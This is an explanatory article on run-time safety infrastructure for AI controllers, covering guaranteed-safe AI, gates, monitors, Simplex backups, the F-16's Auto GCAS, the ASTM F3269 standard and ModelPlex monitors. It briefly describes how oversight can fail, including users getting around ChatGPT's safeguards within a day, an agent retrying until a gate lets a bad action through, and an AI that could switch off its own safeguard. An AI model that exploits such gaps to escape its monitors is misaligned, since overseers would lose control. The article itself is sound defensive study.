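# Deployment infrastructure for high-assurance AI: the hardware and software that enforce safety constraints at run time

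## What surrounds an AI agent in a guaranteed-safe system

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that outsiders can inspect, either a proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of harm. The term comes from the 2024 position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They point out that evaluators spent several months on ChatGPT before its release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

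In their definition, the guarantee applies to the agent and "other physical, hardware, and software components" taken together. Those other components make up the deployment infrastructure, which checks the agent's actions, detects when an assumption has broken, and takes over when one has. It includes the machines on which all of this runs.

### World model, safety specification, verifier

A world model is a mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. Formally, it is a function that takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because some uncertainties can't be given a single defensible probability. For example, nobody knows the precise probability of what a given pedestrian will do next. A modeller can instead specify a class of things pedestrians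 might do and require that the system stay safe under all of them.

A safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed and done so far. The verifier computes or estimates this number to show, by proof or probability bound, that the agent meets the specification relative to the world model. The system qualifies if the number is in a permissible range. For a driverless car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model that includes the car's own components, other road users, the road and the weather, and a specification written as a rulebook in which some rules outrank others.

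Each part can vary in quality, and the paper grades verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). Strong guarantees start at level 8, where a tester at least knows what share of possible situations has not been examined.

In machine learning, "world model" usually refers instead to an internal representation that a system has learned from data and uses to predict what comes next. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that such models predict well but typically leave operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints outside the model. A learned model may capture that poor visibility goes with collisions, but a safety argument requires knowing how the risk changes for a particular car as visibility gets worse, and past what point the argument no longer applies.

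A world model used for a safety guarantee can be imprecise, but it must not rule out anything that can really happen. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that only limits the temperature to below 50 degrees. If the real temperature never reaches 50, any safety proof based on that limit holds. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and some things that cannot. This imprecision makes the system less useful. In another of Ammann's examples, a screen for dangerous DNA that blocks any viral protein able to open a way into human cells would also block some helpful gene therapies.

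### What the proof leaves open

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof about a model is not a proof about the world. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete symbolic rule sets, and that even with such rules, no one could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. One of Dickson's examples, which Ammann quotes, is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee about the landing.

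Ammann concedes that every such guarantee is about a model, and responds partly with overapproximation and partly with equipment. A monitor compares incoming data with the model's predictions, and the system has a more conservative mode of operation to fall back on. Ammann also limits the approach to domains with solid science behind them, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. This seems a fair reply to Dickson, but it makes safety depend much more on the equipment and less on the proof.

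Dalrymple and colleagues' 2024 paper covers this equipment in two paragraphs of its Discussion section. It proposes monitoring the system at run time and disabling the AI if there are signs that the world model is inaccurate. Because switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would itself be dangerous, the paper adds a trustworthy backup, suited to the domain, that can bring the system to a safe state. It also proposes that operators deploy the agent for a limited period, after which operations shut down or move to a safe mode unless the verifier has cleared the agent again. Shorter periods make verification easier, because the verifier has less of the future to cover. The proposals are tentative ("it might be desirable") and do not specify how large a deviation from the world model should trigger the handover, how fast the handover must be, or how anyone would come to trust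 the backup.

Engineers who certify aircraft and railway systems have worked on those questions for decades, and some of them doubt the larger project of guaranteed safe AI. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call proposals for it "speculative" because they think nobody understands AI components well enough to show that they are free of faults. They advise assuming that the AI will fail and surrounding it with simpler guards that engineers can check by conventional means. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want much the same equipment around the AI.

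### Adding up the risk

A little probability shows how the proof and the equipment share the work. Call the verifier's proved bound d. Harm can come about while the world behaves as the model allows, and the proof limits the chance of that to d. Or the world departs from the model, and then the proof gives no protection at all. What remains is the chance that somebody or something steps in. So:

P(harm) ≤ d + P(the model fails and no safeguard catches the failure in time)

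To catch a failure in time, the monitor has to detect it while the backup can still avoid harm, the switch to the backup has to work, and the backup then has to do its job. If any of these steps breaks down, the failure counts as uncaught.

Suppose the verifier has proved a bound of one in a million for a day's operation, the model fails on one day in a thousand, and the safeguards miss one failure in a hundred. The total risk for the day is then 1 + 10 = 11 in a million. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would reduce that only to about 10, while making the safeguards ten times better would reduce it to 2. With numbers like these, more work on the proof is nearly wasted until the monitor and the backup improve.

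Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved a bound of the same additive form. An untrusted program, which could be a language model, proposes actions, and a checker either lets each one through or hands control to a certified fallback. Over a whole run, the probability of a violation is at most the residual risk of the design-time safety argument plus the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the checker's list of permitted actions contains a bad one. The bound holds whatever program proposes the actions, even an adversary that can see everything the checker cannot. Its most important condition is that the program has no other route to the controls. Any error in the world model would have to be counted in the residual risk of the design-time argument, and Wan and colleagues leave open how to calculate that risk.

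### Why approvals may need to expire

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound on the effect of model error over time. Suppose that at each step the world model is wrong with probability at most e, and that the verifier has proved the agent safe for n steps relative to the model. Then the agent should be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − e)^n.

If e is 0.00001, or one in a hundred thousand, and the agent takes one step per second, its guarantee over an hour (3,600 steps) is 0.99999^3,600, or about 96%. Over a day (86,400 steps), the guarantee falls to about 42%, even with a flawless proof and a very good model. Keeping it at 99% for a full day would require an e of roughly one in nine million.

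These figures are lower bounds, and the true chance of avoiding harm may be higher because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. But the bounds hold only if the error rate stays below e at each step, given that the model has held up until then. If e is only an average chance of error for each step taken separately, the lower bound is 1 − ne, and the figure for the day drops to about 14%.

Expiry alone does not fix this. Twenty-four hourly approvals that use the same model and no new evidence multiply out to the same 42%. Renewal helps when the verifier uses what the system has observed since the last approval, so that an error in the model is found after an hour instead of persisting through the day.

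Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, found that model error similarly weakens safety guarantees for software agents. Their model reduces an agent's history to a few yes-or-no facts. If the omitted history can change the next step's probabilities by a total of up to η across all outcomes, the certified bound on harm rises by at most η/2 per step. With η = 0.01, the bound rises by up to ten percentage points over a 20-step task.

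### The parts, from the action down to the chip

Each action the agent proposes goes first to a gate, a component that passes or blocks the action before it takes effect. The verifier may approve a whole policy in advance, or it may check each output at run time and so serve as the gate itself. Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, took up the idea under the name "gatekeeper".

Baheri and Wei built a gate for language-model agents, which act by calling software tools. The gate has a table listing the permitted calls for each combination of yes-or-no facts. It uses logs of past runs to bound the probability of irreversible harm at a stated confidence level. In their tests with the gate in place, seven controllers, six of them running on language models with public weights, produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes.

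A gate is more likely to let a bad action through if the agent can keep proposing alternatives until one is approved. Wan and colleagues calculate that if a gate wrongly approves a bad action 5% of the time, every candidate is bad, and the gate's errors are independent, a bad action passes with probability 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. The agent need not be hostile, since such systems normally try again after a refusal. Wan and colleagues propose having the gate compute the full set of permitted actions before it sees any proposal, and controlling the chance that the set contains even one bad action.

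A gate can also apply its rules correctly to an inaccurate model of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby divide a world model into a domain model, which describes how things move and interact, and a local model, which records what is around the system at the moment. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never correctly predicted her path. The error was in the local model, and even perfect laws of motion in the domain model would not have corrected it.

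A runtime monitor compares what the system observes during operation with what its designers assumed or the world model predicted. An observation that the model rules out, or a run of observations too improbable to accept, falsifies the model. Milder warnings are also useful. For example, if a car's safety argument includes a one-metre gap between the car and pedestrians, frequent breaches of that gap suggest dirty sensors or a mistaken assumption well before anyone gets hurt.

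A monitor or gate is limited by what its sensors can distinguish. Wan and colleagues proved that when two situations produce identical readings but call for different decisions, a gate's risk of approving a harmful action and its risk of blocking a safe one must add up to at least 1. A gate that rarely approves harmful actions in such cases must therefore block nearly all the safe ones too, and only better sensors can remove this tradeoff.

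When the monitor raises an alarm, the main controller can no longer be trusted, and control passes to a simpler, better-understood backup controller. The switch must happen before the system leaves the recoverable set, meaning the states from which the backup can still avoid every unsafe state. In the driverless-car example, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup a smaller specification than the main system and a world model with weaker assumptions. The weaker assumptions matter because a backup that relied on the assumption that had just failed could not be trusted either.

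The backup is meant to bring the system to a safe state, a condition it can stay in without causing harm, such as being parked in the case of a car. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines "safe" as the absence of unreasonable risk. The paper warns that a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for wherever a car ends up when it cannot finish its trip, may still be too dangerous to meet that definition.

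A fail-safe system responds to a fault by giving up its function and moving to a safe state. The usual example is a train that stops on the track. A fail-operational system keeps working at full performance despite the fault, and a fail-degraded one keeps working safely but at reduced performance. Stolte and colleagues illustrate this with electronic steering driven by two motors. A motor that goes limp when it develops a fault is fail-safe. Whether the steering as a whole is fail-operational depends on whether the other motor can supply all the force the car needs. The labels apply only to particular faults, so a system that is fail-operational when one motor fails may be dangerous if both do.

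Stopping looks easier for software. Baheri and Wei assume that their agent can halt and hand over to a human without causing harm, from any state that is not already unsafe. That assumption would need checking for an agent halfway through moving a company's database.

The gate, monitor and backup provide little protection if the agent can bypass them. Isolation prevents the agent from reaching the controls, the safeguards or their data except through channels that the designers chose. Safety engineers have long used this approach, which they call partitioning. They separate the few functions that safety depends on from everything else, partly to protect those functions and partly to limit how much of the system needs the most scrutiny.

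The isolation runs on hardware, and attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Dickson, quoted by Ammann, raises a more basic doubt about how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Part of the answer is attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running.

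### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, and people have to check it by means other than the guarantee itself. A good design leaves the AI agent out of the trusted base, but what remains can still be large. *Containment Verification* (2026) presents a proof about the software boundary around an AI model that does not depend on the model behaving well. However, the proof applies to an abstract description of that boundary, not the Python code that runs, and it does not cover timing, hardware or side channels (information leaks through such things as power use). An experiment also found a case where verification succeeded while the running system went unmonitored, because the checks did not test whether every part of the safety condition had any content.

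Adding safeguards reduces risk less than multiplying their failure rates would imply. Two safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million, provided their failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to establish independence by testing and no strong reason to assume it, since some situations are hard to interpret and may defeat every safeguard at once. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several safeguards thought to be independent, such as the failure of a camera shared by a monitor and its backup.

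Developers justify relying on the trusted base with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Testing can supply only part of that evidence. For airliners, the target is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if the only evidence is that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for the same number again, so demonstrating the airliner target by testing alone would take about 115,000 years. Engineers who understand the design need less testing. If they are already 95% confident, from examining how the system works, that it contains no faults, a failure-free test supports a prediction about ten times as long as the test. Engineers can reach that confidence about a small gate or a simple backup controller, but Bloomfield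 and Rushby do not think they can reach it about a neural network.

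## Aircraft that take control from the pilot or a learned controller

In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", which describes the Simplex architecture, a design for safely using a controller that nobody can verify. The untrusted main controller, which can be arbitrarily complex, runs the machine. A switch hands control to a simple, trusted backup if the system is about to leave the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can still keep it safe. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

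### The Simplex architecture

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose programmers have proved that Bubble Sort, which is slow, always sorts correctly, and they also have a much faster program that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter items. They set a timer and check in a single pass that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The final answer is correct whatever the fast program does, and the total time has a known limit.

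A controller's output is rarely this easy to check. Nobody can tell from one movement of an aircraft's control surfaces whether it was the right one. Sha's switch therefore tests only whether the backup could still recover the system after the command is carried out. If so, the switch allows the command, even a poor one.

Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is sophisticated software that Boeing wrote for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. Under the normal controller, the 777 should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

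Sha's three conditions are that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the backup or the switch, that the backup runs on time, and that it keeps working through every fault the designers planned for. None of these concerns the quality of the main controller, which does not have to be software. In another of Sha's examples, the main controller is a hospital patient who can press a button for more morphine, and the pump has to be safe however often the patient does so.

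This independence is useful for AI because developers often change learned controllers. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes, and verification gets no harder as that controller grows more complex. "Run time assurance" is the aviation term for this family of designs. Hobbs and colleagues add that it should increase confidence in a system whose main controller already deserves some confidence, and should not be used to make up for a bad one.

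### When to switch: a car approaching a wall

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that are currently acceptable from the recoverable set, the smaller set of states from which the system can stay acceptable. In their example, a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash.

For a car heading straight at a wall, the backup controller is full braking. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the deceleration under full braking. The car stops in v/b seconds and travels v²/(2b) in that time, so it is in the recoverable set if d is at least that distance.

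The switch cannot use that formula directly, because it makes a decision only once every T seconds. If it leaves the main controller in charge, the main controller has the car for a whole period, and the worst it can do is accelerate at the maximum rate a. The car then covers vT + aT²/2 during the period and ends it at a speed of v + aT. Braking from that speed takes a further (v + aT)²/(2b). The main controller may therefore keep control for one more period only if

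d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

For a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a = 3 and b = 6 metres per second squared and a switch that decides every tenth of a second, the three terms are 2.0, 0.015 and 34.3 metres, totalling about 36.4 metres. Ignoring the delay gives only 33.3 metres.

Leaving out those three metres could cause a crash. Suppose the switch used the shorter figure and found the car 33.4 metres from the wall. It would not brake for another tenth of a second, during which the car could close to 31.4 metres and speed up to 20.3 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes 34.3 metres, so the car would hit the wall at about 6 metres per second (21 km/h) with its brakes fully on. The required distance rises to 48.9 metres if the switch checks every half second, and to 65.6 metres if it checks every second.

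Checking one period ahead is enough to protect the car indefinitely. If the inequality holds, the car will still be in the recoverable set when the period ends, and the switch then checks again. If the inequality fails, the backup applies the brakes, and a car braking at rate b stays in the recoverable set until it stops. This is true however the main controller chooses its commands, provided the brakes deliver 6 metres per second squared, which they would not do on ice.

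A switch that checks each command can intervene less often than one that assumes the worst case. If the main controller commands gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, the same formula with a = −2 requires only 34.7 metres. At 35 metres, the worst-case rule would take over, while a switch that checked the command would leave the main controller in charge. But checking the command depends on the car doing what the command specifies for the whole period.

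### Computing the recoverable set beforehand or checking during operation

A car on a straight road has two state variables, and its recoverable set can be written as a one-line formula. Engineers can derive the formula in advance, and the switch only has to evaluate it while the car is driving. Few machines are that simple. Hobbs and colleagues note that the methods for computing such sets scale badly and, for complex systems, may produce a set far smaller than the true one. A switch that uses too small a set takes over unnecessarily.

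The switch can instead check recoverability during operation. At each step, it simulates what would happen if the main controller's command took effect and the backup then took over. It approves the command if the simulated path stays safe and ends in a state where the system can remain safe indefinitely. A car can stand still in a safe place, a fixed-wing aircraft can fly a holding circle, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. One simulated path is far easier to compute than the whole recoverable set, and if the surroundings change, the switch only needs new inputs. However, the computation has to finish in time, and predictions get less reliable the further ahead they reach.

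Checking commands at run time also makes it possible to use an unverified backup controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which both controllers can be wrong. At each step, the main controller proposes a command, and the backup controller plans a sequence that starts with that command and is meant to leave the system permanently safe. A decision module simulates the sequence. If it is safe, the module stores it as a fallback and carries out the first command. If the sequence is unsafe, a controller crashes, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

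Mehmood and colleagues proved that this design is safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a safe sequence and the module accepts only permanently safe ones. A module that rejected every sequence would meet the second condition but be useless, so they also proved that the main controller keeps control at every step if all its commands are recoverable, the backup finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the module accepts that sequence.

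The tests used simulated F-16s that start on a circle and all head for its centre. The backup used neural networks that compress the rules of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had mostly analysed that system with two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two jets come within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. When the decision module enforced a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the new design interfered less with the jets' routes, letting them pass at 1,600 feet while the networks alone pushed them 5,342 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone allowed a collision, and the new design kept the jets at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

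The half-foot margin above the limit is meaningful only if the simulation is nearly exact. The decision module and its model of the aircraft must therefore still be trusted, even though the backup no longer has to be. The module can allow for error by computing every position that a machine might reach instead of a single path. This took about two milliseconds on a laptop for seven simulated robots.

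Aircraft are harder to simulate. Mehmood and colleagues' program ran about 55 times faster than real time for each jet. Simulating the next minute of flight for fifteen jets, one after another, would take about 16 seconds, but the design makes a decision every two seconds. An overrun would not be dangerous, because the stored plan continues, but the main controller would lose control unnecessarily. Avoiding this would require faster code or several processors working at once.

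### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance

Since late 2014, the US Air Force has flown F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Lockheed Martin developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. Here the pilot is the untrusted main controller. Pilots of fast jets sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out, become disoriented or fixed their attention on something else. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics in which such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

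Auto GCAS stores a digital terrain map and reads the jet's position and motion from its navigation system. It continually predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with the terrain ahead plus a safety buffer. If the path touches the buffer, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control as soon as the jet is on course to clear the terrain. This is the online version of the recoverability check, with the terrain map and the jet's known performance as the world model.

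The F-16 has only this one recovery manoeuvre, which makes the recoverable set smaller than it could be, since a turn might save a jet that a pull-up cannot. But engineers can verify a single manoeuvre in advance, an old aircraft's computer can predict it quickly, and pilots recognise it from their training. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine manoeuvres.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g at more than 400 knots. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor, in another aircraft, radioed the student to recover. As the instructor shouted the order a third time, Auto GCAS rolled the jet level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

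In December 2026 Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary, announced that Israel's F-16s would get the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). He said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin gives the same figures on an undated page, so they may leave out recent cases. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives figures of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, and says the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes into the ground. A count of saves cannot confirm that percentage, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. The US Navy plans to fit Auto GCAS to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, Aviation Week reports.

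### Why preventing collisions ranks third

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements. The system must first do no harm, then not interfere with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, though they admit it may seem backwards for a collision avoidance system.

Under "do no harm", Auto GCAS must not take over during aerial refuelling, when the jet is too slow for the recovery manoeuvre, or when a part the system relies on has failed. A faulty navigation unit, for example, might cause it to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot must also be able to interrupt a recovery. Under "do not interfere", the system must stay inactive during landings, and the pilot can choose a level of protection or turn the system off.

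In doubtful cases, Auto GCAS does nothing. This is reasonable with a pilot who is almost always competent, because the jet is no worse off than it would be without the system. It would be a poor default for an untrusted AI controller. If a sensor failed and the safeguard shut itself down, the AI would be flying unguarded when it might also be receiving bad data. The pilot can also disable Auto GCAS, despite being the untrusted component, but a designer would have to prevent an AI from doing the same.

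The off switch also makes false alarms a safety problem. In a study of Auto GCAS's development, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would leave them without its protection in a real emergency. Real emergencies are rare, so even infrequent false alarms can far outnumber saves. Lockheed Martin says that more than 600 US Air Force F-16s have the system. If 600 jets each flew 200 hours a year, twelve saves in twelve years would be one save per 120,000 flight hours. One false alarm every 1,000 hours would then mean 120 false alarms for every save.

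In a 1995 study of how late the system could wait, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before the recovery would just scrape the ground. From the results they set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that left does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

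This leaves little room for error. The jet in the 2016 incident was losing more than 900 feet of height per second, so 1.5 seconds was about 1,400 feet. That margin has to cover any inaccuracy in the map, the navigation data and the predicted manoeuvre. A larger margin would tolerate larger errors but would also trigger more unwanted recoveries. Similarly, adding ten metres to the braking rule in the earlier car example would protect against weaker brakes, but the driver could never park within ten metres of the wall.

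Auto GCAS lets pilots adjust this tradeoff within limits. Its normal mode has buffers that suit most flying, and a second mode has smaller buffers, which give less protection, for deliberate low-level flight. The designers also required terrain data accurate enough to avoid nuisance recoveries. Hobbs and colleagues mention lift doors as a machine that needs the opposite balance. The doors should reopen at the slightest sign of a person in the way, since a needless reopening does almost no harm.

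### What the ASTM standard requires

ASTM International, a standards organisation, wrote requirements for this type of design in unmanned aircraft. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) allows an aircraft to contain a "complex function", such as machine-learning software, that was not developed to normal aerospace practice. An appendix works through ground collision avoidance and treats the pilot as the unassured function, noting that a licence does not cover every way a person can fail.

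The standard requires four parts around the complex function, each supported by the kind of evidence that the function itself lacks. An input manager checks incoming data for errors and inconsistencies. A safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft or both. A recovery function is the backup controller, and a switch passes on the output of whichever source the monitor has selected. Exactly one source must be selected at every moment, and the recovery function's output must be ready when the monitor selects it. A separate safety assessment determines how much evidence each part needs, based on the harm that a failure of the complex function could cause.

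The designer must also work out where the protection applies. For each recovery function, the designer identifies the operating conditions in which it can keep the aircraft safe, and for each monitor, the conditions in which it can detect misbehaviour. The system's coverage is the overlap between what the recovery functions cover together and what the monitors cover together:

coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

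Using the system outside its coverage violates the standard. For example, if a drone can recover only by landing where it is, it has no coverage over a lake, however good its monitor is.

The standard distinguishes the bounds that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts, which must lie inside those bounds. In the car example, the wall is the bound and 36.4 metres is the threshold. The designer must quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, so T in the braking rule would have to include the sensor delay, the computing time and the time the brakes need to build up force, as well as the interval between decisions.

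ASTM's guidance on false alarms is a recommendation, not a requirement. Designers should choose a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate and write that rate into the specification. They should also prevent chattering, in which control switches rapidly between the two controllers. Chattering can wear out machinery, and one remedy is to have the backup keep control until the system meets a separate condition for release. Auto GCAS does this by continuing its recovery until the jet is clear of the terrain.

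F3269 sets no maximum failure probability or false-alarm rate, and it excludes the integration of hardware and software from its scope. A designer could follow it and still have the hardest part of the safety case to write. Following it requires extra parts, but the designer can then change the complex function after certification with little change to the approval.

### Learned controllers in the X-62A

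The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test autonomous flight. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. In December 2022, developers loaded the programme's AI agents into the jet and flew it for several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the jet flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

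Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. The team sometimes uploaded new AI software while the jet was in the air, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Simplex suits this pace of change only if the changes stay in the untrusted part. A Simplex design tries to keep a learned controller from being classed as flight-critical.

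The safety layer that Kohler describes consisted of safety pilots on board, who could disengage the AI independently of it but never had to during the dogfights. This reverses the roles in Auto GCAS, where the machine backs up the pilot. F3269 permits a human backup, but a person needs time to notice a problem and react. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart.

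The flights showed that the team could test learned controllers in a real fighter without an accident, which DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, described as their purpose. Officials would not say how often the AI won. The 21 flights are weak evidence of reliability. Even if no safety pilot had intervened on any of them, that record alone would give only about an even chance of another 21 flights without intervention, by Bloomfield and Rushby's rule. James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, told Breaking Defense that there was no route to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

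Since then the Air Force has begun to test automatic limits. In April 2026 an AI agent in the X-62A carried out 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights. It used live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied more on simulated targets. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, ran alongside these flights. Its engineers installed another developer's agent and evaluated safety rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits that operators set. Such rules could take over part of the safety pilots' job and can act faster than a person.

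Another programme, VENOM, adapts ordinary F-16s for the same sort of testing. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, July 2026) reports that the first of them has flown with an add-on kit that lets an AI agent control the jet. The pilot uses a single switch to change between human and AI control. The engineers left the F-16's core software unchanged, so the AI is added to flight software that the Air Force already trusts.

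## Monitors derived from proofs about moving vehicles

A Simplex switch uses a model to predict whether the backup could still save the vehicle, so it can decide wrongly if the model is wrong. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016, extending their 2014 conference paper of the same name) describes a way to test the model too, while the vehicle is moving. The method starts from a computer-checked proof that a vehicle is safe relative to a model, and turns the proof into short calculations that the vehicle's computer can repeat in every control cycle. The proof applies to the actual trip only while the readings pass these tests, and a backup takes over when they fail.

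### Proving a car and its controller safe together

A computer-controlled car is a hybrid system, which combines step-by-step decisions with continuous motion. Mitsch and Platzer model such a system as a loop in which the controller picks any command that a rule permits, and the vehicle then moves according to differential equations until the next decision.

For the car heading towards a wall, the rule permits any acceleration between −6 and 3 metres per second squared if the car is at least the switching distance away. Closer than that, it permits only full braking. Decisions come at most 0.1 seconds apart. In between, the distance d and the speed v change at the rates

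d′ = −v, v′ = u

where u is the acceleration that the controller has commanded. Because the rule leaves open how to drive well, a single proof covers every controller that obeys it, including a neural network.

The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, remains true after every pass through the loop and guarantees safety. Here, the invariant is that the car stays in the recoverable set, d ≥ v²/(2b), where b is the braking rate. Engineers write the claim in differential dynamic logic, a language for statements about all possible runs of a hybrid system. The theorem prover KeYmaera X then checks every step of the proof.

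Nobody can prove in advance that a real car matches the model, because nobody has a complete description of the car. Mitsch and Platzer instead check one trip at a time. At each step, their method, ModelPlex, checks whether the model could have led from the previous sensor readings to the present ones. Testing the invariant instead would raise the alarm too late, because the proof that braking works applies only while the invariant holds.

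### The three monitors

In its original form, that question involves differential equations and every possible run of the loop, which is too much for a car's computer to work out in milliseconds. The theorem prover does the hard part beforehand. It tries to prove that the answer is always yes, and fails, because many pairs of readings do not fit the model. What remains unproved is a set of plain equations and inequalities about the two readings, and these become the monitor. For the car, with t the time between readings and a plus sign marking the new ones, they are

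v⁺ = v + ut, d⁺ = d − vt − ut²/2, v⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t ≤ 0.1

together with the rule about which u the controller may choose. The car's computer only has to insert the numbers.

ModelPlex produces three monitors of this kind:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | When new sensor readings arrive | Whether the model could have led from the last readings to these | The vehicle is safe at this reading, if all earlier pairs passed too |
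| Controller monitor | After the controller picks a command, before the vehicle carries it out | Whether the rule permits the command | The command preserves the invariant, as long as the vehicle then moves as modelled |
| Prediction monitor | At the same point as the controller monitor | Whether the invariant would survive the next period if the motion deviated from the equations by up to a stated bound | The vehicle stays safe until the next reading, if the deviation is within the bound |

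In the proof for the model monitor, the first reading satisfies the starting conditions, and each pair of readings that passes corresponds to a run of the loop. Joined together, these make the whole trip one long run of the model, so the original proof, which covers all such runs, applies to it.

The model monitor alone cannot rule out unsafe behavior between readings, because a vehicle could deviate from the model and return to it within a tenth of a second. Mitsch and Platzer show that no guarantee is possible without some limit on how far actual behavior can deviate from the model, since unlimited deviation "just is unsafe, no matter how hard a controller tries". The vehicle is safe at and between readings if all three monitors pass throughout, the sensors are correct, and the deviation stays within the limit.

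A simulated water tank shows why checking commands is not enough. The tank could hold one unit of water, and its controller acted every two seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller monitor rejected an inflow that could have made the tank overflow. Between 12 and 14 seconds, extra water entered at 0.05 units per second. The controller's commands in that period were permissible, so the controller monitor did not reject them, but the model monitor detected the extra water at 14 seconds. Draining the tank then kept it safe because the disturbance was small.

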